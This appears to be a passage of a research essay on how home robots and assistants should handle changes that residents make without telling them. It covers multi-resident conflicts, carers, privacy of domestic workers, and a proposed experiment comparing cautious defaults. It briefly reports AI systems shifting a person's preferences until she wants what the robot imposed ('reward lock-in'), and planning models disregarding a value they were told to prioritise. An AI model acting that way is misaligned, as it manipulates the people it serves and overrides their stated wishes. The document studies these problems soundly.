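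Fathers in these families more often set up the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it when a child was still awake or too cold. One mother had to use her husband's phone to change the air-conditioning schedule. If an assistant sends its questions to that phone, the husband answers them all, and even if he answers honestly, the assistant will not learn what his wife wants.

One mother in the study asked of a device that everybody wants to control, "who should it listen to?" She thought the family had to agree first. A father in another family hoped that automation would spare everyone such conversations: "The best way is no communication." The mother's view seems better for the mugs, because the robot can discover that Nora and Sam disagree but can't tell from what it sees in the kitchen which of them should give way.

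Software can detect some disagreements early. *Impact Conflict Detection of IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (Chaki, Bouguettaya and Lakhdari, 2024) describes a method that estimates each resident's preferences from past use of devices and looks for clashes. But after an unannounced change, those records are out of date, so the method could report a conflict that Nora and Sam settled last week or miss one that began yesterday.

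### Children, guests and carers

Some robots have built-in rules about whose arrangements count. Golem-III, the robot that asked about the noodles, also finds a Coke on the snack shelf. It tells its user, Luis, that his child probably misplaced the drink, and offers to take it back to the drinks shelf. The robot hasn't seen the child move it. *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* explains that the robot reasons backward from the misplaced drink to a rule that would account for it. Under one rule in its knowledge base, anything the child moves is misplaced, and a second rule treats Luis's partner the same way. Luis can refuse the offer, which is a safeguard, but the robot never asks the partner, and its rules rule out the possibility that the partner moved the drink for a legitimate reason.

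Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *COMMET*, deal with people who get in the way while a robot is working. Their system looks for four kinds of conflict:

| What has gone wrong | Some of the robot's options |
|---|---|
| The object it needs is missing | Ask people nearby, or look for something similar |
| Somebody is using the object or the space | Wait, or speak to the person |
| The object's state has changed, such as a full container or a closed door | Ask people nearby, or make a new plan |
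| Another person talks to the robot or gives it orders | Ignore them, stop and talk, or switch to the new person or task |

The system can also inform its user and wait in every case. The user first chooses a response to each of 20 example conflicts and rates its urgency. A language model then uses these answers to predict what the user would want in a new case. In a preliminary test, the best version was right about 77 percent of the cases that contained a conflict, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues don't report how well the system predicts what users want.

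COMMET learns only the instructing user's preferences, and everyone else is treated as a disturbance in its training data. If Nora sends the robot to collect the mugs and Sam tells it to leave them, the robot responds to Sam as Nora would like, which may mean ignoring him. This is reasonable when the other person is a visitor who wants to chat, but harder to justify when they live in the home, as Sam does.

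Children are often right too. In one of the families that Hong and colleagues visited, a father left a pan drying over a low flame, and nobody noticed until his daughter saw it the next morning. In another, a visiting grandmother switched off the air conditioning by hand because she wasn't used to the automatic controls, and the family found out when the room got hot. An assistant shouldn't treat her action as a new convention or switch the cooling back on while she is sitting there. It could follow her wishes during the visit and return to the old schedule when she leaves.

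Changes made by carers are harder to handle, because carers often move things for someone else's sake. A carer might put the mugs on the shelf because the resident can no longer reach the cupboard. A robot that follows only the instructions of the son who installed it will put them back out of reach, but if it obeys the carer in everything, the resident may lose her say over her own kitchen. If the resident can answer, the robot should ask her. If she can't, the household probably has to decide in advance who speaks for her, and about what.

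### When the robot is one of the people moving things

Suppose Nora now lives alone and wants the mugs on the shelf. Every evening the robot finds them there and puts them in the cupboard, and every morning it finds them in the cupboard. Only the evening sightings are evidence of what Nora wants. With γ at 0.9, a robot that counts only those sightings adopts the shelf on the seventh evening. If it also counts the mugs it put in the cupboard itself, it takes 15 evenings. If Nora stops moving the mugs back after two weeks, that robot never adopts the shelf, and every later sighting seems to confirm that the mugs belong in the cupboard.

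There is evidence for this worry. STREAK, the system that created extra work for its simulated resident, learned partly from its own rearrangements. The wife who gave in over the water heater shows that people do stop resisting, although in her case it was her husband who kept changing the setting back.

If Nora has only resigned herself to the cupboard, a question can still bring out what she wants. It is worse if the robot has changed her mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem formally. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how she judges what happens, including her preferences and beliefs. When an agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, the next state and the next θ both come from

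T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

so the action can alter what she wants as well as where the mugs are. An agent influences her if the likely course of θ differs from what it would have been had the agent done nothing. A robot that returns the mugs until Nora prefers the cupboard has influenced her, even if nobody meant it to.

Carroll and colleagues show that an agent that serves the preferences a person had when it first learned them can cause "reward lock-in", where it keeps her in that earlier state or pushes her back into it. Retraining the agent from time to time may not help, because by then she may sincerely ask for what she already has. For example, when the robot asks Nora about the mugs, she sincerely answers "cupboard".

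Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's past, present or possible preferences should count. All eight either permit influence she might not want or are too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule allows the robot to do only what is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference she could come to have. If she could come to want the mugs in either of two places, the robot may not move them from one to the other. The researchers also point out that choosing between a person's earlier and later wishes is a bit like choosing between the wishes of two people. Applied to Nora and Sam, the same rule requires the robot to leave the mugs where they are, which again favours whoever moved them last.

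Later work mostly accepts that some influence is unavoidable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant tied closely to someone's past preferences fits her less well as she changes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following the careful test would often mean doing nothing, and they propose limits on influence instead. One limit depends on whether the person would approve of what happened, judging by the preferences she ends up with. That wouldn't protect Nora if the robot had already won her over. Kanwal and Tran propose other limits, including one on manipulation, but they present the whole scheme as a sketch.

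### Recording who placed each object

The simplest remedy is for the robot to record its own moves. If it recorded putting four mugs in the cupboard and finds them back on the shelf the next morning, it should treat that as a correction. Finding them still in the cupboard is not evidence that anyone wants them there. The record can also show that the robot has put the same mugs away every night for a week, which is a good reason to stop and ask.

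The record also makes other people's changes easier to identify. The robot could compare how it last left the kitchen with how it next finds it, and attribute any difference to another person or a pet. It can learn a good deal about what people want from the changes they make. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person corrects a robot by rearranging the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. Because only the moved object can explain the correction, it is easier to work out what the person cares about.

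The robot can't tell from a record of its own moves why a mug has stayed where it put it. Nora may approve, may have given up or may not have opened the cupboard. The record also doesn't identify who moved the mugs back, and a system that tries to identify the person may get it wrong. In one family that Hong and colleagues studied, the voice assistant understood an eight-year-old boy best, so his mother often had him give her commands, which a log would list under his name.

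Hong and colleagues suggest that settings should show whose comfort they serve, who changed them and why, and that residents should have to confirm old defaults from time to time. This could bring the argument over the mugs into the open before Nora gives up. It could also give Sam a dated list of everything she has moved.

For someone who works in the home, such a list is close to surveillance. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, drew on interviews from 2022 and 2025 with householders, domestic workers, officials and activists in Jordan. Jordan's 2023 data protection law made people more aware of privacy, but some households began citing it to justify monitoring their workers, since hardly anyone checks what happens inside private homes. Many of these workers are migrants who can't change employers without written permission, so they are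 in no position to object to a robot that logs which cupboard they opened. In Britain, *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) cites earlier findings that whoever installs a device generally decides how it is used.

Telling the robot to be discreet may not be enough. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how ten models that can plan robots' actions would act in thousands of computer-generated household scenes. The models tended to choose actions that favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that went against their usual choice, the models picked the wrong action about 80 percent of the time.

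It is safer not to store the names of the people who move things, or to store them only briefly. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025) lists measures that researchers have proposed for shared homes, including collecting less data, storing it temporarily and giving guests separate profiles. A robot can keep records of its own moves indefinitely, because they mostly describe the robot, and mark every other move "not me". It then can't tell Nora's moves from Sam's, but it can still see that the mugs keep going back and forth, which is enough reason to mention the mugs when Nora and Sam are both at dinner.

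## How cautious defaults could be tested

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle most of these arguments. In it, researchers would change a home's arrangements without telling the agent, let the residents react to what the agent does, and measure the problems each default causes them. This section proposes such an experiment, with many parts taken from published tests. Researchers would first compare five policies in simulated homes, where they can replay the same events many times, and then try the best two with real families.

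### A hidden schedule of changes

Each simulated home runs for 120 days. Nothing changes for the first 20 days, so every agent can learn where things go. After that, the home changes on a schedule the agent never sees.

| Event | Example | Number per home | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | The household moves its mugs to the shelf for good | 4 | Leave them there and put clean ones on the shelf |
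| One-off exception | Mugs stay on the shelf during a five-day visit | 3 | Leave them, then go back to the cupboard |
| Returning routine | A bad shoulder keeps the mugs on the shelf for ten days, and again a month later | 2 (one routine, twice) | Follow the routine, and adapt faster the second time |
| Second resident's change | Nora wants the shelf while Sam still wants the cupboard | 1 | Leave them and raise the matter once |
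| Clutter | Somebody puts mugs down on the shelf and forgets them | 50 stray objects | Put them away |

Each home would have ten intended changes and 50 stray objects. These events would involve many kinds of object, but every type of event should sometimes begin with the same sight, such as four mugs on the shelf. Otherwise an agent could do well by learning what clutter looks like. Half the events should also include a visible clue to the cause, such as a suitcase in the hall, so that researchers can measure how much clues help.

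In this test, residents' preferences change one at a time, whereas Liang and colleagues changed all of a user's preferences at once in their four-phase test. The returning routine follows Wang and Srivastava, who made the same resident ill twice. They also fixed each home's events before running any of their memory systems, so that every system faced the same days. Fixing events in advance is harder when the agent moves things, because where a mug is depends partly on what the agent did the day before. Researchers can still fix what the simulated residents want and when they change their minds, but the residents have to respond to what the agent does.

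Wang and Srivastava included some objects that the illness didn't affect, such as razors, towels and notebooks. The new test needs unaffected objects too, to check whether an agent overreacts, for example by moving towels or asking about them because the mugs have moved.

### Five policies

- Fixed memory: the agent learns for 20 days, then puts everything where it belonged at the end of that time.
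- Silent inference: it keeps estimating p, the probability that somebody moved an object on purpose, and acts on the more likely reading.
- Asking: it uses the same estimate but asks a resident whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold.
- Leaving things alone: below the same threshold, it doesn't touch the object. If it isn't sure where clean mugs go, it stacks them on the counter.
- Acting with a report: it acts exactly as silent inference does, then sends the residents a message such as "moved four mugs from the shelf to the cupboard", with a button that reverses the move and corrects its memory.

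All the policies except fixed memory estimate p the same way, so any difference between them comes from how the agent uses the estimate. Researchers should run the asking and leaving policies at several thresholds, much as Xu and colleagues did to plot success against annoyance. At a threshold of 100 percent, the leaving policy becomes the strict rule of never moving anything a person has put down.

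### What to count

The main measure is the share of intended changes that the agent undoes at least once while somebody still wants them. An agent that clears the same mugs five mornings in a row has undone one change, and researchers count the repeats separately. The repeats matter most for the policy of acting with a report, because the argument for it is that each mistake happens only once.

Clutter left untouched is the share of stray objects still out of place at the end of the next day. The number of questions per day includes questions that nobody answers. Researchers should count reports separately, because reading 40 of them a day is a lot of checking for a household.

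An agent's adaptation time is the number of days from the change to the first of three consecutive days on which it puts everything in its new place. Xu and colleagues warn that a measure of recovery depends on choices like this three-day requirement, so researchers should also try requirements of two and five days. If an agent never adapts, researchers should report that instead of leaving it out of the average.

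For the returning routine, the measure is the number of days the agent takes to adapt the first time minus the number it takes the second time. Both counts must cover only the start of each episode. When preferences changed in Xu and colleagues' simulation, the agent that had learned its user's traits once and then stopped learning took an average of 115 steps to recover. When the preferences changed back, it took no steps because its old memory was right again, although it had learned nothing in between.

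An agent may also adapt quickly the second time only because it sees the mugs in their new place that morning. To separate remembering from relearning, researchers can score the agent's first decision about each object, made before it has seen that object move. Wang and Srivastava tried a similar restriction, but it left only two to five cases for each memory, too few to compare, so a new test needs many more homes.

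The last measure is losses that nobody can undo, such as an object thrown away or a pile of papers shuffled. Researchers should list each one, since an average that included hundreds of misplaced mugs would hide it. If an agent makes 1,000 moves without such a loss, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). At 20 moves a day, that would be one loss about every 17 days. After 100,000 simulated moves without a loss, the upper end would be one loss about every four and a half years.

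### Controls

A test can't rely on the reversal rate alone, because an agent that does nothing never reverses anything. On the schedule above, doing nothing scores 0 percent for reversals and 100 percent for clutter left out, while putting everything back scores the opposite. Asking about everything scores 0 percent on both, provided somebody always answers, but takes 60 questions. A policy is useful only if it does better than these three on reversals, clutter and questions combined.

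Some tests of caution leave this control out. In Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, for example, every instruction calls for holding back. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes a better-balanced benchmark. Fifty people watched videos of indoor spaces and suggested questions they might ask a robot there. About 32 percent of the 500 questions reviewed were too ambiguous to answer from what the robot could see. The benchmark includes both answerable and ambiguous questions, so an agent has to know when to answer as well as when to decline. A household test likewise needs plenty of real clutter that the agent ought to clear.

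Other homes should have only clutter and no intended changes. An agent with fixed memory ought to do best there. Any questions that an agent with another policy asks in these homes, and any extra clutter it leaves, are drawbacks of that policy's caution. These drawbacks matter a lot if most homes rarely change.

The simulated residents also need to differ in how they correct the agent. In one version of each home they say what went wrong, in another they silently put the mugs back, and in a third they put up with the mistake. Xu and colleagues name missing and delayed feedback as a problem for agents that learn from it, and Liang and colleagues' simulated users always gave feedback after an error. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports a study of a home assistant with similarly varied users. Each of 50 simulated people came in four versions, which preferred either comfort or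 less air conditioning and either volunteered details or waited for the assistant to ask. This is an easy way to find policies that depend on talkative users, though according to the paper, such results aren't evidence that real users would be satisfied.

Researchers should run each policy twice under identical conditions. When Wang and Srivastava ran one set of prompts twice, the share of correct first guesses differed between runs by 1.9 points on average, and by 6.3 points in one home. Differences between policies that are smaller than these may be due to chance.

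### Simulated homes that already exist

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* introduces the HOMER dataset, the oldest of the obvious starting points for a test. HOMER simulates five households, each with 108 objects in four rooms, over 50 days of training and 10 of testing, using daily schedules supplied by online workers. The robot predicts which objects the resident will need in the next half hour and moves them in advance. It moved 40.5 percent of these objects to the right place and 3.8 percent to the wrong place, and missed the rest. It also disturbed 0.8 percent of the objects that nobody needed, compared with 4.7 percent for the best earlier method. The researchers write that they believe real users would rather miss some help than have things moved unnecessarily, but they didn't test this belief, which is the main assumption behind cautious defaults.

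HOMER+ has three households, 24 activities, and 60 days of training followed by 10 of testing. Its residents vary more from day to day, eating cereal on some mornings and oatmeal on others. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* measures success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the robot moves the wrong objects or fails to move ones it should. The older HOMER model scored 0.43, and a new model that was also told what the resident was doing scored 0.57. Letting the robot ask questions raised this to 0.60, and it asked one for about 18 percent of its predictions. At one prediction every ten minutes from six in the morning until midnight, that would be about 19 questions a day for a gain of 0.03, so the new test counts questions per day.

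The residents of HOMER+ never change their routines, as its creators point out. In *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026) added disturbances to make HOMER-Noise. They used a language model to generate extra movements by people, pets and toddlers, such as a toddler dropping a spoon on the floor. Their system counts which activities and objects usually follow one another, and uses a language model when its predictions are uncertain. On an F1 score that combines activities and objects, it scored higher than the HOMER+ model by 0.09 with disturbances from people, 0.20 with pets and 0.05 with toddlers.

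Unfortunately, HOMER-Noise treats a person's reorganizing as noise, just like the dog's, so if a resident moves the mugs to the shelf, a robot does well by ignoring it. For the proposed test, researchers would have to divide the human movements into intended changes and accidents, and make some of the intended changes last. The simple counting method would still be useful. On the original HOMER+ data, it scored 0.72 without the language model and 0.73 with it, compared with 0.74 for the HOMER+ model. It trained in about eight seconds, while the HOMER+ model took more than three hours. That speed is a big advantage when every agent has to keep learning in dozens of homes.

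Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLines*, generated household histories lasting several days, in which people talk, move things and change device settings, sometimes out of the robot's sight. They used these to create 21 planning tasks, averaging 7.6 actions each, and 310 questions about what had happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, their own memory system scored 0.71 on the questions and 0.68 on the plans, while the best of four others scored 0.58 and 0.54. Their system marks a fact as uncertain when somebody may have changed it unseen, which is close to the growing doubt a household agent needs. But a smaller follow-up test had only six questions about hidden changes, and the system averaged 0.28 on those.

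One WorldLines history shows how easily a designer can build in the wrong answer. Late one evening, Bob sets the coffee timer to 04:00. The next morning the robot resets it to 07:00, his usual weekday time. In the story, Bob had made a mistake because he was tired, so the robot was right. But he would have set the same time if he'd had an early flight. The proposed test needs both versions, with the robot given the same evidence in each. WorldLines also can't measure how Bob reacts to an agent under test, because the agent only answers questions or writes plans after the events are over.

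MEMENTO tests whether agents use what they know about a person. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, gave agents 438 tasks in 12 simulated scenes. Each agent first carries out a task with full instructions, including details such as which cup is the user's favourite. Later it gets the same task without that detail and has to remember it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0 to 85.1 percent, and to 63.9 percent when a task required two memories. Agents remembered personal objects better than routines, and sometimes relied on common sense instead, as when one put toys on a table although the user kept them on a bench.

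In MEMENTO, the goal is the same both times the agent does a task, so an old memory is always right. This makes it a good preliminary check, because an agent that can't apply a correct memory will also do badly after a change, and researchers might wrongly blame its default. Kwon and colleagues tested models that are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

Counting unwanted reversals and corrections requires residents who react to the agent, and none of these test beds has them. Wang and Srivastava's simulator is probably the best base because it has several residents, a hidden cause and public code. Eight placement rules determine all of the illness's effects on the objects in their questions, so adding guests or a permanent reorganization shouldn't take many more. Adding residents who notice what the agent has done and respond would be more work.

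### How many homes

Wang and Srivastava's longer runs used three simulated homes, which is too few. Their estimate of how much better one of the notes-only memories handled the second illness had a margin of error of 22.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of homes, so reducing it to 5 points would take about 3 × (22.6/5)², or 61 homes, if others vary as much as those three did. Simulated homes cost little enough to make that practical.

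Real homes are not, so the trial needs a more careful sum. Suppose silent inference reverses 20 percent of intended changes and researchers want to know whether asking cuts that to 10 percent. (Both figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured the rate in real homes.) They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With reversal rates r₁ and r₂, the number of changes needed in each group is

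n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. Here that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 196 changes.

This would be enough if every change came from a different home. But changes in the same home tend to turn out alike, because the same people put things down in the same way and the same robot watches them. With m changes per home and a correlation of ρ between them, researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten changes per home and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 372 changes, or 38 homes.

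Even if the trial runs long enough to record 20 changes per home, each group still needs 29 homes. A higher correlation matters more, since at 0.3 each group needs 73. Nobody knows the true correlation, so a small pilot should estimate it first.

Two groups of 38 require 76 homes, so researchers have to recruit about 96 if one household in five drops out. Testing all five policies would mean comparing four of them with fixed memory, which calls for a stricter standard of proof. That would take 53 homes per group, or 265 before dropouts, which is why researchers would use simulation to choose two policies. Having each home try both policies in turn would need fewer homes, but three months of checking up on the first robot would affect how a family treats the second.

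A test in the same 76 homes could also measure clutter. With 50 stray objects per home and the same correlation, it would detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in the share of objects left out.

### Consent and excluded objects

In real homes, residents make their own changes, and they would behave differently if they knew which weeks counted toward the results. Researchers can withhold those dates until the end of the trial and still obtain informed consent by explaining beforehand what the robot may do, what it records, and that only some weeks count. If the robot follows 40 household conventions, the household changes each about once a year, and half the weeks count, collecting ten scored changes would take about six months.

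Researchers also have to find out which changes the residents intended. Every two weeks, a researcher could show the residents dated photographs of places where something had moved, mixed with photographs of places where nothing had, and ask what they had meant. The robot must never receive the answers. The person who classifies the changes shouldn't know which policy the robot is using.

Every adult in the home must agree to a trial that puts cameras in the kitchen, and anyone must be able to pause the robot or have recordings deleted. Researchers should stop recording when guests or domestic workers are there unless those people have freely agreed, which may be impossible for someone whose employer is asking. The trial should at least follow Kwon and colleagues' recommendation that systems with this kind of memory process data on the device and keep as little of it as possible.

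Whatever policy a trial is testing, the robot shouldn't touch medicines, walking aids, hearing aids, keys, passports, loose papers, knives, hot pans or anything irreplaceable, and it shouldn't throw anything away. Software assistants shouldn't control locks, alarms or medical equipment. Residents can add to these exclusions at any time without giving a reason. Because of the exclusions, a real trial can provide very little evidence about permanent losses, so that evidence has to come from simulation.

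### Results for and against each default

Researchers should publish their pass marks before they generate the schedules, because almost any policy can look good on one of the six measures if the marks are set afterwards. The marks below are a starting point. Silent inference is the baseline for the three policies that involve residents or hold back.

| Policy | Results that would count for it | Results that would count against it |
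|---|---|---|
| Asking | It halves unwanted reversals with no more than one question a day, and asks far less in homes where nothing changes | It asks just as often in those homes, or it stays confident in a stale memory and doesn't ask |
| Leaving things alone | It halves unwanted reversals and leaves at most 20 points more clutter | Its scores for clutter and days to adapt are close to those for doing nothing |
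| Acting with a report | It seldom repeats a mistake, even when residents correct it silently | It keeps repeating mistakes unless residents speak up, or it causes a loss that nobody can undo |
| Silent inference | It reverses about as few changes as the cautious policies, from the first morning on | It keeps following the guests' arrangement after they leave, or takes weeks to accept a lasting change |

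Fixed memory could also do surprisingly well. If no other policy clearly beats it in real homes, people may change their arrangements too rarely for the choice of policy to matter much.

More likely, one policy will lead to fewer reversals and another to fewer questions. To choose between them, researchers need to replace the invented penalties in the rule for when to ask with residents' own ratings. At each interview, residents should rate a recent question, a wrong move and a job left undone on the same scale.
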